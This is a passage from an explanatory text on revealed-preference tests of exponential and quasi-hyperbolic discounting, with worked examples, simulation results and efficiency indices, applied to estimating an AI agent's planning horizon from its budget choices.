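In the failing example, we can pair 60 with 44 and 63 with 40. Each choice supplies one larger and one smaller amount, so the sequence is balanced. The dates of the larger amounts add up to 0 + 11 = 11 and those of the smaller amounts to 1 + 10 = 11, so the condition on dates holds. The product of the price ratios is (1.10/1)·(1/1.05), or about 1.048, which is above 1, so the choices violate the axiom.

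The reason for the condition on dates becomes clear if we multiply the inequalities v_i ≤ v_i′ together. In a balanced sequence the λs cancel, leaving

∏(p_i/p_i′) ≤ δ^(∑t_i − ∑t_i′).

If the larger amounts come later in total, the exponent is positive and the right-hand side is at most 1 for every allowed δ, so a price product above 1 rules out every allowed δ. If the two totals are equal, δ drops out and the right-hand side is 1. If the larger amounts come earlier, the right-hand side can exceed 1, and the sequence only puts an upper bound on δ. For example, the pair 60 and 44 has a price ratio of 1.10 and gives δ ≤ 0.909, which is not a violation by itself.

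An upper bound from one sequence can still contradict a lower bound from another. The axiom covers this case because we can repeat each sequence until the dates balance. In the example, each pair alone is consistent with some δ, but the two joined together violate the axiom.

This argument proves that every exponential discounter with concave utility obeys the axiom. The harder part of the theorem is the converse, that all data that obey the axiom fit EDU. The proof uses the standard fact that if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply some of them by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. In the example, the two inequalities add up to log 1.10 ≤ log 1.05, which is false. When the logarithms of the prices are rational, the multipliers can be whole numbers, and each one is the number of times to repeat a pair in a sequence that violates the axiom.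 Echenique and colleagues extend the result to other prices by approximation.

The axiom is useful for explaining a failure, since a reader can check a short sequence by hand. The linear program is easier to use for running the test, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of choices.

### Two choices that pass

Suppose choice A stays the same, but choice B offers 20% more for waiting instead of 5%. Each token in choice B then buys 1 unit at step 10 or 1.20 units at step 11, and the agent takes 40 units at step 10 and 72 at step 11.

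| Amount taken | Choice | Step | Price | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | B | 11 | 1 | λ_B/δ^11 |
| 60 | A | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10·λ_A |
| 44 | A | 1 | 1 | λ_A/δ |
| 40 | B | 10 | 1.20 | 1.20·λ_B/δ^10 |

Choice A still requires δ ≤ 0.909. Choice B alone now requires only δ ≥ 1/1.20, or about 0.833. Each choice on its own is therefore consistent with any δ from 0.833 to 0.909, but the two choices together may not be.

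Comparing the choices narrows this range. Take δ = 0.85. According to choice A, marginal utility at 60 is then 1.10·0.85 = 0.935 times its level at 44, a fall of 6.5%. According to choice B, marginal utility at 72 is 1/(1.20·0.85), or about 0.980, times its level at 40, a fall of only 2%. This is impossible, since the range from 44 to 60 lies inside the range from 40 to 72, and marginal utility never rises. It must fall at least as far over the wider range as over the narrower one, so

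1/(1.20·δ) ≤ 1.10·δ.

This gives δ² ≥ 1/1.32, so δ must be at least 1/√1.32, or about 0.870. The corresponding balanced sequence pairs 72 with 60 and 44 with 40. The bound has δ squared because the dates of the larger amounts exceed those of the smaller ones by two steps in total.

The agent's discount factor therefore lies between about 0.870 and 0.909, and its effective horizon between about 7.7 and 11 steps. The evaluator learned this from two questions, without assuming a formula for utility. One solution is δ = 0.9 with marginal utilities of 1.134 at 40 units, 1.111 at 44, 1.10 at 60 and 1.05 at 72.

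The axiom gives the same result. If we add the pair 60 and 44 twice to the sequence that gave the lower bound, the dates on each side add up to 12 and the price product is 1.10²/1.32, or about 0.917, which is below 1.

The choices failed the test at a 5% rate and passed at 20%. The boundary is 10%, or a price of 1.10. If the agent keeps putting 40 tokens on the sooner date in choice B, the two choices pass at any price of 1.10 or more. At exactly 1.10, they fit only δ = 1/1.10, with constant marginal utility between 40 and 66 units. An agent with that discount factor and utility would be indifferent between many ways of dividing the tokens. As with pairs of single rewards, offering a slightly different price settles whether indifference could explain the choices.

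### Bounds on the discount factor and the horizon

Finding the bounds by hand becomes tedious with more than a few choices. The evaluator can instead have the program minimise log δ subject to the same inequalities, then maximise it, and take the exponential of each answer. For the passing example, this gives bounds of 0.870 and 0.909. Every δ between the bounds also fits, because a weighted average of two solutions to a set of linear inequalities is also a solution.

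Sometimes one of the bounds is missing. With only choice A, the solver will report that the minimum of log δ is unbounded, because an agent that hardly cares about the next step could also take 60 now and 44 later. The evaluator should then offer higher interest rates until the agent takes more of the later reward. If the upper bound is 1, the evaluator should try lower rates.

The restriction δ ≤ 1 excludes agents that prefer later rewards for their own sake. In the earlier example, a token bought $1 now or $0.90 later, and the agent chose $20 now and $72 later. Without the restriction, that choice would pass with a discount factor for the whole delay of at least 1/0.90, or about 1.11. An evaluator who wants to allow a preference for later rewards can delete the line log δ ≤ 0. The axiom would then apply only to sequences in which the dates on each side have the same total.

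If δ = 1, the agent gives every future step the same weight as the present. The sum of the weights, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, grows without bound, so the effective horizon is infinite. In an episode with a fixed final step, the number of remaining steps sets the horizon. If the upper bound on δ is 1, the choices place no upper limit on how far ahead the agent looks, although the lower bound on δ may still imply a minimum.

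Converting both bounds into horizons helps in deciding whether the agent has answered enough questions. The range for δ in the passing example is about 0.039 wide and covers horizons from 7.7 to 11 steps, but a range of the same width from 0.96 to 0.999 covers horizons from 25 to 1,000 steps.

A single choice can force δ to equal 1. Suppose a token buys 1 unit at either of two dates, and the agent takes 40 units sooner and 60 later. Since the later units are no cheaper, an exponential discounter could take more of them only if it did not discount at all. Echenique and colleagues prove that if the data contain such a choice, or a combination of choices with the same implication, they fit EDU only if they fit it with δ = 1. Dates then no longer matter, and every balanced sequence must have a price product of at most 1. Choice A would fail this stricter test, because an agent with δ = 1 has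 no reason to take more of the more expensive reward. One careless answer at a zero interest rate can therefore make an otherwise consistent agent fail.

### Weaker models

When an agent fails the test for EDU, the evaluator can relax the program and run it again. For quasi-hyperbolic discounting, every date after step 0 gets an extra unknown, log β. The expression for log v at those dates becomes

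log v = log λ + log p − t·log δ − log β,

while the expression for step 0 stays the same. Adding log β ≤ 0 restricts the model to present bias. (One line of the appendix by Echenique and colleagues has this inequality the wrong way round, but the matrix they build from it is correct.)

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting can explain the failing example. In choice A, β applies only to the later reward, so the condition becomes β·δ ≤ 0.909. In choice B, β applies to both rewards and cancels, so δ must still be at least 0.952. With β = 0.95 and δ = 0.955, β·δ is about 0.907 and both conditions hold. The comparison across the choices also holds, because marginal utility falls by about 0.2% between 44 and 60 units and by about 0.3% over the wider range from 40 to 63.

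Minimising and maximising log β shows that β could be anything from about 0.866 to 0.955. Adding β means we learn less about δ, which can now be anything from 0.952 to 1, so the data no longer put an upper limit on the horizon.

The axiom changes accordingly. As Echenique and colleagues explain, β cancels if equally many of the larger and the smaller amounts come after step 0. In the failing example, both smaller amounts come after step 0, but only one of the larger amounts (the 63) does. The sequence that ruled out exponential discounting therefore does not rule out a β below 1.

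Even weaker models treat each log D(t) as an unknown, as in the test for single rewards, or drop the discount function entirely. In a time-separable model, the agent may have a different concave utility function at every date, so the program compares only amounts taken at the same date.

| Model | Discount term for step t | The axiom applies to balanced sequences in which |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | t·log δ, with log δ ≤ 0 | the dates of the larger amounts add up to at least as much as those of the smaller ones |
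| Quasi-hyperbolic, β ≤ 1 | t·log δ, plus log β after step 0, both at most 0 | in addition, at least as many larger as smaller amounts come after step 0 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, any β | the same, without the limit on β | in addition, equally many larger and smaller amounts come after step 0 |
| Decreasing discount function | log D(t), falling with t | each larger amount can be matched with a different smaller amount that comes no later |
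| Any discount function | log D(t) | each date appears equally often among the larger and the smaller amounts |
| Time-separable utility | none | both amounts in each pair come at the same date |

Data that pass the exponential test pass all the others. Data that fit some discount function also fit time-separable utility. In every pair of models in the table, one is a special case of the other, except for quasi-hyperbolic discounting with any β and a decreasing discount function. That pair is an exception because, when β is above 1, quasi-hyperbolic discounting can give the next step more weight than the present.

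The program can also test for the hyperbolic pattern, in which the ratio D(t)/D(t+1) falls at every step, without assuming the hyperbolic formula. Echenique and colleagues add this condition, which is also linear in logarithms, to the program for a decreasing discount function. Their software cannot impose a strict inequality, so they require the logarithm of the ratio to fall by at least 10^−12 at each step.

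For the quasi-hyperbolic test, an evaluator must also decide which dates count as the present. Echenique and colleagues try versions in which the first few dates all count as the present and β applies only afterwards. An evaluator might do the same for an agent that acts many times a second, since its present may include more than its first step.

Time-separable utility is hard to reject unless the choices share dates. The failing example passes this test automatically because choices A and B have no date in common. If choice B had instead concerned steps 0 and 1, the same amounts would have failed. The sooner reward would be cheaper in choice B than in choice A, yet the agent would take less of it (40 against 60) and more of the later reward (63 against 44). No concave utility functions for the two dates could produce both choices. The choices would still satisfy GARP, since every division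 available in choice B would also be available in choice A. Assuming time-separable utility is therefore stronger than assuming that the agent maximises some utility function.

The weaker tests also need stricter conditions for collecting data. A quasi-hyperbolic agent may plan one division at step 0 and prefer another at step 10, so Echenique and colleagues assume that it commits to each division when it first chooses. An evaluator should collect all the choices at the same point and carry them out without letting the agent revise them. The exponential test does not need this assumption, because an exponential discounter would not want to revise its choices.

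### Concave utility and a single kind of reward

The program depends on concavity because its equation describes only the effect of moving a small amount of reward from one date to another. With concave utility, a division that satisfies the equation is the best one available, but if utility is convex, so that each extra unit adds more than the one before, it could be the worst.

An exponential discounter with convex utility can therefore fail the test. Suppose an agent has δ = 0.8 and u(x) = x + x²/100, so it always puts its whole budget on one date. It takes 10 units now over 12 at the next step, because it values them at 11 and about 10.8. But it prefers 1,150 at the next step to 1,000 now, because it values them at 11,500 and 11,000. If each pair gives the two ends of a budget, the first choice requires δ ≤ 10/12, or about 0.833, and the second requires δ ≥ 1,000/1,150, or about 0.870.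 The program finds no solution, even though a single discount factor produced both choices. A convex agent can also pass with the wrong δ. The earlier agent with δ = 0.81 and u = x² makes the same budget choices as one with δ = 0.9 and linear utility, so the program's bounds contain 0.9 and may exclude the true value.

*Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) describes a method that does not assume that utility is concave. The method forms a grid from zero and all the amounts the chooser took in the data, and compares each chosen division only with the affordable divisions on that grid. The paper proves for choices under risk that if some increasing utility function passes these comparisons, one exists that accounts for the choices from the full budgets. It also applies the method to discounted utility. For a fixed δ the comparisons are linear in the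 unknown utilities, so an evaluator could repeat the linear program for many values of δ. The agent with δ = 0.8 would pass at its true discount factor. However, allowing more utility functions can only widen the range of δ that fits, so the evaluator may learn less about the horizon.

The other restriction is that each date can have only one kind of reward. With several kinds, the evaluator can no longer rank everything the agent took from smallest to largest, and taking logarithms no longer makes the problem linear. Browning devised a test for many goods in 1989, and Gauthier's *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency* (2024) builds an efficiency index on an equivalent test. The restriction doesn't matter for an agent that collects a single numerical reward. An evaluator who offers a language model money in some budgets and computing time in others should test the two sets of choices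 separately, unless there is a good reason to convert money and computing time into a common unit.

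## What a pass shows

A pass shows that an exponential discounter could have made the recorded choices, but the agent may discount in some other way. *Are consumers rational?* interprets a passed GARP test in a similarly limited way.

The difference can badly distort an estimate of the horizon. Suppose an agent adds up reward linearly, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.999, and an evaluator offers it two budgets to split between step 0 and step 10. The agent waits only if the gross interest rate is above 1/(0.8·0.999^10), or about 1.26, so it takes everything now at a rate of 1.10 and everything later at 1.50. These choices pass, and the program gives a δ between 0.960 and 0.991 and a horizon between 25 and 105 steps, but the agent's weights add up to about 800 steps. The bounds cover every exponential discounter that would make these choices, but they don't cover this agent, which isn't exponential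 because its β is below 1.

A second start date could expose this agent, but whether it does depends on the interest rates on offer.

### Choosers with known parameters

Echenique and colleagues tried their test on simulated choosers whose discounting they had set. Each chooser had utility x^α/α and quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and divided Andreoni and Sprenger's 45 budgets. There were 11,781 choosers, one for every combination of 11 values of α from 0.8 to 1, 51 values of daily δ from 0.95 to 1, and 21 values of β from 0.8 to 1.2. A β above 1 is a future bias, which gives extra weight to everything that is not immediate.

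| Choosers | Number | Passed, continuous budgets | Passed, whole tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved utility, no bias | 510 | 510 | 510 |
| Curved utility, present or future bias | 10,200 | 2,501 | 6,913 |
| Linear utility, with or without bias | 1,071 | 939 | 939 |

All 510 unbiased choosers with curved utility passed, as unbiased choosers must. The 51 unbiased linear choosers must also have passed, so the other 888 passes came from the 1,020 linear choosers with a bias, a pass rate of 87%.

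These shares depend on the grid of parameters, so they are not the probability that a biased agent will pass. Many of the simulated choosers were extremely impatient. At δ = 0.95 per day, a reward 35 days away keeps about 17% of its weight, whereas Andreoni and Sprenger estimated a δ of about 0.999 for their subjects as a group.

Another simulation by Echenique and colleagues uses values closer to those human estimates, with α = 0.897 and δ = 0.999. Before they added noise to the choices, choosers with a β of 0.974 or 1.05 failed the exponential test, and choosers with a β of 0.995 or 1.007 passed. So with curved utility and continuous budgets, the 45 budgets can detect a bias of a few percent but not one below 1%.

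### Corner choices

Linear choosers pass so often because they put each budget entirely on one date, unless they are indifferent. Waiting k steps at a gross interest rate of R requires δ^k ≥ 1/R, and refusing to wait requires δ^k ≤ 1/R. If all the budgets have the same delay, these conditions conflict only when the agent waits at one rate and refuses to wait at a strictly higher one, so every other pattern of corner choices passes.

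Very impatient agents never produce such a conflict because they never wait. A linear chooser with δ = 0.95 per day and no bias would need a gross rate of about 6 to wait 35 days, and Andreoni and Sprenger offered at most 2. This chooser takes the sooner payment in all 45 budgets, as does any linear chooser with the same δ and a β between 0.8 and 1.2.

Echenique and colleagues prove a result about patient agents in their Proposition 4. In a convex time budget experiment where the sooner reward never costs less than the later one, an agent's choices always fit EDU if it takes none of the sooner reward whenever that reward costs more. An agent with δ = 1 and u = x could have made all these choices, because it takes everything later at any positive interest rate and doesn't care how it divides the budget at a rate of zero.

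Most of the human passes fit this pattern. Of Andreoni and Sprenger's 97 subjects, 29 passed the exponential test, and 24 of them met the condition of Proposition 4. The choices of those 24 are compatible with no discounting, but also with a bias small enough that the interest on offer outweighs it.

Corner choices are more common when choosers must allocate whole tokens. A chooser with α = 0.98 has nearly linear utility. If a unit of budget buys 25% more discounted reward at the later date, the chooser balances its marginal utilities by making the later payment 1.25^50, or about 70,000, times the sooner one. On a continuous $20 budget it leaves about $0.0003 on the sooner date, and the program can use the exact sizes of such small amounts to detect a bias. If it must allocate whole tokens, it leaves nothing there. In the simulation, the number of biased choosers with curved utility who made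 no interior choice rose from 700 to 4,746 when the budgets became discrete.

An AI agent that adds up reward linearly will often pass, whatever its discount function, and so will an agent that always picks the largest total. The latter waits at every positive interest rate, which fits δ = 1, but it might be comparing the amounts and ignoring the dates. An agent that weights all rewards equally for 100 steps and ignores later ones makes the same choices if every date offered falls within those 100 steps. The program would then put no upper limit on the agent's horizon, even though the agent ignores rewards after step 100.

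Longer delays help distinguish these agents. The agent that picks the largest total will wait 10,000 steps for an extra 10%, but the agent with the cut-off and an exponential discounter with δ = 0.999 won't.

### Choosers that take nothing immediately

A present bias can also stay hidden because the agent never takes an immediate reward. As the discussion of interest rates noted, its choices then fit either both the exponential and the present-biased model or neither. This is Echenique and colleagues' Proposition 3, which follows quickly from their axioms. The axiom for present bias adds only one condition to those in SAR-EDU, that at least as many larger amounts as smaller amounts come after step 0. The larger amount in a pair is always positive, so if the agent takes nothing at step 0, every larger amount comes later. The added condition then always holds, and the two axioms rule out the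 same choices.

By contrast, a future-biased agent can fail the test without taking any reward at step 0. Consider a linear agent with β = 1.2 that keeps 90% of a reward's weight over a 10-step delay, apart from β. It waits when offered equal amounts at step 0 and step 10, because 1.2·0.9 is more than 1. It refuses 5% interest to wait from step 50 to step 60, because 0.9·1.05 is less than 1. It fails because it waited 10 steps at 0% interest but refused to wait 10 steps at 5%.

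In Andreoni and Sprenger's data, everyone whose choices fitted quasi-hyperbolic discounting also fitted exponential discounting. Corner choices may not fully explain this. Carvalho, Meier and Wang's subjects chose corners much less often, yet Echenique and colleagues found that the choices of only 12 of the 1,060 fitted quasi-hyperbolic but not exponential discounting.

### Power against random choice

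The power of a test is the probability that it rejects an agent that does not fit the model, so it depends on the agent. The usual benchmark, from *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987), is an agent that picks a point uniformly at random from each budget line.

Echenique and colleagues generated 10,000 such datasets for Andreoni and Sprenger's 45 budgets, and none passed the exponential test. None passed on the 12 budgets used by Carvalho, Meier and Wang either. Echenique and colleagues also built artificial subjects by drawing each choice from those that real subjects had made on the same budget, and again none passed. But 87% of the biased linear choosers passed on Andreoni and Sprenger's budgets.

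Random choice is too easy a standard because random choices soon contradict each other. Echenique and colleagues themselves call it "admittedly crude". Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, object that it ignores where people actually choose. In their example with two crossing budget lines, random choosers violate GARP about 12% of the time. If two real subjects choose on either side of the crossing, mixing their choices at random produces a violation 25% of the time. If both choose well away from the crossing, mixing their choices never produces a violation, so the experiment had little chance of detecting inconsistency in them.

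Andreoni and colleagues also discuss a weakness of mixing real subjects' choices. If some subjects are patient and others impatient, an artificial subject assembled from both will look inconsistent even when every real subject is a perfect exponential discounter. The zero pass rate for the mixed subjects is therefore also weak evidence of the test's power.

### Weighing the pass rate against the difficulty of the test

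A pass is weak evidence for a theory if almost any data would pass. *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) accounts for this with a measure of predictive success that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991. The measure is the share of real subjects who passed minus the share of all possible datasets that would pass, called the area. In revealed-preference work, the area is usually the pass rate of Bronars's random choosers. A score near 1 means that most subjects passed a test that few random choosers would pass, and a score of 0 means that subjects passed no more often than random choosers.

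*Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (Demuynck 2015) derives confidence intervals for this score and applies them to the purchases of 671 Spanish households. Its figures imply that about 92% of the households passed GARP, but so did about 90% of random choosers, for a score of 0.012. For a version of exponential discounting with many goods, the score was 0.0013, with a confidence interval that includes zero. That test was demanding, but apparently only one household passed it. Because a low score can come from either an easy test or a low pass rate, an evaluator should report the pass rate and the area as well as the difference.

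This measure can't correct for a weak benchmark. For Andreoni and Sprenger's budgets, the area is zero for exponential, quasi-hyperbolic and time-separable utility, so each model's score equals its pass rate (0.30, 0.30 and 0.52, respectively). Time-separable utility, the loosest of the three models, scores highest, and subjects who passed only because they always waited count as much as any others who passed.

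A better benchmark leaves out behaviour that nobody expects. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure how restrictive a model is by fitting it to simulated datasets that satisfy some basic condition, such as a preference for more money. A model that fits nearly all of them is not restrictive. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) pairs this measure with completeness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) defines completeness as the share of the possible reduction in prediction error that a model achieves.

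A small example shows how much the basic condition matters. Suppose an evaluator offers interest of 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% for a 10-step delay, starting at step 0 and again at step 50, and the agent always puts its whole budget on one date. There are 2^8 = 256 ways to answer the eight questions, and 13 of them pass under the rule for corner choices, so an agent that tossed a coin each time would pass about 5% of the time.

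Now suppose only that higher interest never makes the agent less willing to wait. It then has a threshold at each start date and waits at every rate above it. Four rates allow five thresholds per date, so there are 25 possible patterns, including all 13 that pass. If the agent's thresholds at the two dates were picked independently and at random, it would still pass 52% of the time.

### Measuring power before running the test

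An evaluator who wants to distinguish exponential discounting from hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting should measure power against agents of those kinds. This takes no data from the real agent, so it can come before the test:

1. Choose a set of rival agents. It should include hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounters over the plausible range of k, β and δ, each with linear and with curved utility. Agents with a hard cut-off are worth adding if the horizon matters.
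2. Compute how each rival would divide the planned budgets. If the real agent must allocate whole tokens, the simulated ones should too.
3. Run the linear program on each rival's choices and record the share that fail, separately for each type and size of bias. A single overall percentage would depend too heavily on the grid.
4. Run it on some exponential discounters with concave utility as well. They should all pass, and if one doesn't, there is a mistake in the code or a problem with rounding.
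5. Look at the rivals that passed, change the dates and rates, and repeat until the test catches nearly all rivals whose bias is large enough to matter.

The next table does this for five rival models with linear utility, using the same 10-step delay starting at step 0 and at step 50. The evaluator first tries the four rates above, then every multiple of 5% from 0% to 50%, then every whole percentage in that range.

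| Rival | Interest needed to wait from step 0 | Interest needed to wait from step 50 | Four rates | Every 5% | Every 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 0.99 | 38.2% | 10.6% | passes | caught | caught |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 0.999 | 26.3% | 1.0% | passes | caught | caught |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.95, δ = 0.99 | 16.4% | 10.6% | passes | passes | caught |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 200% | 18.2% | caught | caught | caught |
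| Hyperbolic, k = 0.008 | 8.0% | 5.7% | passes | passes | caught |

The share of rivals caught rises from one in five to three in five to all five. A rival fails exactly when at least two of the offered rates lie between its two thresholds, because it then waits from step 50 at the lower of these rates and refuses to wait from step 0 at the higher one. One rate between the thresholds is not enough, because an exponential discounter that is indifferent at that rate could make the same choices. For example, the first rival in the table waits for 25% from step 50 and refuses 25% from step 0, as could an exponential discounter that is indifferent at 25%.

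This explains why adding more start dates may not help if the rates are far apart. It also suggests a design that needs fewer budgets than the finest grid, which uses 102. At each start date, the evaluator can offer a rate in the middle of the range, then a lower one if the agent waits or a higher one if it refuses, halving the range each time. About six questions per date locate each threshold to within one percentage point, and the linear program can use these answers like any others. For agents with curved utility, the rule about gaps is not enough because the amounts they allocate to each date also provide information, so the evaluator has to run the program on their simulated choices.

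If every simulated agent with a β of 0.95 or less failed the test with the same budgets, a pass makes present bias that strong unlikely, at least for agents with utility functions and discount factors like those in the simulation. A pass on the four-rate design would not rule out even a β of 0.8.

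## What a failure shows

An exponential discounter that makes one small mistake can fail the exact test.

Suppose an agent with discount factor δ = 0.9 and utility u = √x divides 100 tokens between now and the next step. If each token buys 1 unit now or 1.10 units later, the agent takes 52.9 units now and 51.8 later. If each token buys 1.11 units later, the agent takes 52.7 now and 52.6 later. Taking more now at 1.11 requires δ ≤ 1/1.11, or about 0.901, which 0.9 satisfies. Now suppose the agent mistakenly moves one token from now to later in the 1.10 choice, so that it gets 51.9 units now and 52.9 later. Taking more later at 1.10 requires δ ≥ 1/1.10, or about 0.909, so no single δ fits both choices.

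A failure can also mean that the agent uses a different discount function, or that its preferences are not separable over time, as in the earlier wine example. The exact test does not distinguish between these cases.

### How much error it takes to fail

Echenique and colleagues measured how quickly small errors cause failures. They took their simulated choosers with δ = 0.999 and added a random error to each sooner payment, keeping each choice on the budget line. They generated 1,000 datasets for each size of error.

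| Standard deviation of the error | True exponential discounter passes the exponential test | True exponential discounter passes the quasi-hyperbolic test | Chooser with β = 0.974 passes the quasi-hyperbolic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| $0.05 | 49% | 49% | 21% |
| $0.10 | 17% | 17% | 1% |
| $0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Errors of five cents, less than a third of the value of a $0.16 token, make about half of the exponential discounters fail the test. Errors this small matter because the linear program depends on the order of the amounts, so an error that swaps two nearly equal amounts reverses an inequality. The exponential discounters pass the quasi-hyperbolic test, which allows for present bias, no more often than the exponential one.

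With the same δ and utility function and no present bias, the median real subject's sooner payments missed the model's predictions by about $5.94 (the root mean square over 45 choices). That is more than 100 times the error at which half the simulated choosers fail. Echenique and colleagues tentatively suggest that many subjects therefore failed for structural reasons rather than because their choices were noisy, though they stress that they have no clear benchmark. Their comparison also uses one set of parameters for everyone, so a perfectly consistent subject who was much less patient than average would still miss the prediction by several dollars. An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking the same agent the same question many times and measuring how much its answers vary.

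### Running the weaker models in order

Most people fail the exponential test, so an AI agent that fails it is not unusual. Echenique and colleagues report these pass rates for two experiments:

| Model | Andreoni and Sprenger (97 people, 45 choices) | Carvalho, Meier and Wang (1,060 people, 12 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 29.9% | 21.0% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, any β | 29.9% | 22.2% |
| Decreasing discount function | 39.2% | 27.8% |
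| Any discount function | 42.3% | 29.9% |
| Time-separable utility | 51.6% | 43.3% |

Running the models in this order helps identify which assumption a subject's choices violate, because each step down the table relaxes a different one. Of Andreoni and Sprenger's 97 subjects, 68 failed the exponential test. Adding β explains none of these failures. Allowing any decreasing discount function explains 9, allowing the function to rise sometimes explains 3 more, and allowing a separate utility function for each date explains another 9. The remaining 47 subjects fail every model in the table. In the larger experiment, 601 of the 837 failures (about 72%) remain unexplained.

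For an AI agent, the first model that fits can be informative. The earlier agent with a hard cut-off at step 100 will wait from step 10 to step 60 for an extra 1%, but it won't wait from step 95 to step 105 even to double its reward. No single δ fits both choices, and adding β makes no difference because neither choice involves step 0. A decreasing discount function does fit, and from it the evaluator can see that the agent's weight on rewards drops sharply between steps 95 and 105.

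An agent can fail even the time-separable test because rewards at different dates interact, because it makes random errors, or because its utility is convex. The earlier agent with δ = 0.8 and convex utility is an example of the last case. It discounts exponentially and its utility is separable, but if the two pairs it chose from are the ends of two budgets, no concave time-separable utility function fits its choices.

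People who failed the time-separable test often took more at one date and less at another when the first date's reward had become relatively more expensive. All 601 people who failed in the larger experiment did this, as did 36 of the 47 in the smaller one. Either a non-separable utility function or carelessness could explain this pattern. Repeating the two questions helps distinguish these explanations, because a stable preference should produce the same reversal.

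In most of the exponential failures (58 of 68 in one experiment and 729 of 837 in the other), some choices fit exponential discounting only if δ = 1, and others rule out δ = 1. As shown earlier, a single answer at a zero interest rate can force δ = 1, so an evaluator should check such answers first and rerun the program without them.

### The smallest price change that restores a fit

A measure of distance from the model can distinguish an agent that barely fails the test from one that fails badly. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) develops one for expected utility, the theory that people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. The measure is how much the relative prices in each choice would have to change for the theory to fit. Discounted utility has the same mathematical form, with discount weights in place of probabilities,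 so an evaluator can use the same measure.

In the earlier failing example, waiting earned 10% in one choice and 5% in the other, and no δ fitted both. Both choices would have fitted δ = 0.930 if the gross interest rate had been about 1.075 in each. That would require changing the relative price in each choice by about 2.4%, which can be done by changing each of the four prices by about 1.2%. For the agent that misplaced one token, changing each price by about 0.2% is enough to make its choices fit a single δ.

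The evaluator adds an unknown error to each log p in the linear program, requires every error to lie between −s and s, and finds the smallest s that allows a solution. When s is small, 100·s is roughly the largest percentage change in any price.

Echenique and colleagues prove that, for expected utility, changing the prices is equivalent to changing the probabilities or adding shocks to utility. For discounting, the equivalent is letting the agent's discount weights vary from choice to choice. In the failing example, the agent's one-step discount factor would be 0.909 in one choice and 0.952 in the other. Both are within 2.4% of 0.930, but they correspond to horizons of 11 and 21 steps, so whether the failure is small depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

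The most widely used measure of inconsistency, Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), doesn't work here. It measures how much the budgets must shrink to remove all GARP violations, and a CCEI of 1 means there were none. In a typical convex time budget experiment, the budgets lie inside one another, so choices can't violate GARP and every agent scores 1. Exponential discounting restricts how the agent responds to the slope of its budget, but shrinking the budget leaves the slope unchanged.

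A weakness of the price measure is that a single choice can determine the score. In one experiment analysed by Echenique and colleagues, 172 people had exactly the same score because the same steep budget line required the largest adjustment. They recommend recalculating the score after dropping one or two choices. An evaluator could also report the Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of choices that fit the model together (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*). An agent with one answer far from the model's prediction among 45 would need a large price change but could still score 44/45 on this index. An agent with tiny errors throughout might need only a small price change yet score much lower on the index.

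Consistency scores from one setting may not carry over to another. Chen and colleagues compared 1,055 shoppers' supermarket purchases with their choices in an experiment on risk, and found no correlation between the two sets of scores. An AI agent that answers budget questions consistently may likewise be less consistent when it spends resources during a real task.

### Browning's test and Gauthier's efficiency index

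An evaluator may have only a record of what an agent bought over time, for example how much computing time and data it paid for each day. Browning's 1989 test is for data of this kind, with many goods but only one stream of purchases. Let c_t be the bundle bought in period t, and let ρ_t be its prices, discounted at the market interest rate. The purchases fit exponential discounting if there are a δ of at most 1 and a number u_t for each period such that, for every pair of periods s and t,

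u_s ≤ u_t + δ^(−t)·ρ_t·(c_s − c_t).

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle bought in period t. A consumer who can save and borrow freely shifts money between periods until another unit of discounted spending is worth the same in every period. Marginal utility in period t is then δ^(−t)·ρ_t, and the inequality is the condition that utility is concave. For any given δ the inequalities are linear, so an evaluator can try many values of δ in turn.

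Checking periods two at a time can miss a failure. *Robust Inference on Discount Factors* (Gauthier, 2021) gives an example with two goods over periods 0, 1 and 2. The prices are (1, 1), (2, 5) and (4, 2), and the consumer buys (4, 3), (1, 2) and (3, 6). These purchases satisfy GARP, and each pair of periods fits δ = 1. But at δ = 1 the inequalities for all three periods include u_1 ≤ u_2 − 16, u_0 ≤ u_1 + 11 and u_2 ≤ u_0 + 2, which add up to the contradiction 0 ≤ −3. Smaller values of δ also fail.

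Gauthier turns Browning's test into an efficiency index by raising the cost of every bundle the consumer could have chosen instead. If a bundle actually costs ρ·c, the relaxed test uses ρ·c/e, where e is between 0 and 1. The index is the largest e at which the purchases pass, and 1 − e can be read as the share of income the consumer wasted. The index equals the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures consistency within periods, multiplied by a second index for consistency across time.

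Gauthier applied this to the grocery purchases of 494 households over two years. No household fitted exponential discounting exactly; the highest overall score was 0.956. The average score was 0.955 within periods, 0.837 across time and 0.798 overall, so most of the inefficiency comes from how households spread their spending over time. This doesn't show that they abandoned their plans, because the model assumes that they foresaw their future income and prices. An unexpected bill could lower the score of a household whose preferences never changed. For an agent with only one kind of reward, the score within periods is always 1, so the overall score depends only on behaviour across time.

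The index also yields a discount factor for households that fail. Gauthier's estimates average 0.877 per four-week period, and each household's range is about 0.005 wide on average. These ranges overstate the precision of the estimates, because at the largest e that passes, the inequalities only just have a solution and very few values of δ satisfy them. The same happened in the budget example, where the smallest price change left only δ = 0.930. An evaluator can get a more realistic range by allowing somewhat more error than the minimum and seeing how far the bounds widen. A factor of 0.877 would leave a reward delayed by a year with about 18% of its weight, which seems implausibly impatient for most households.

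### A statistical test that allows for error

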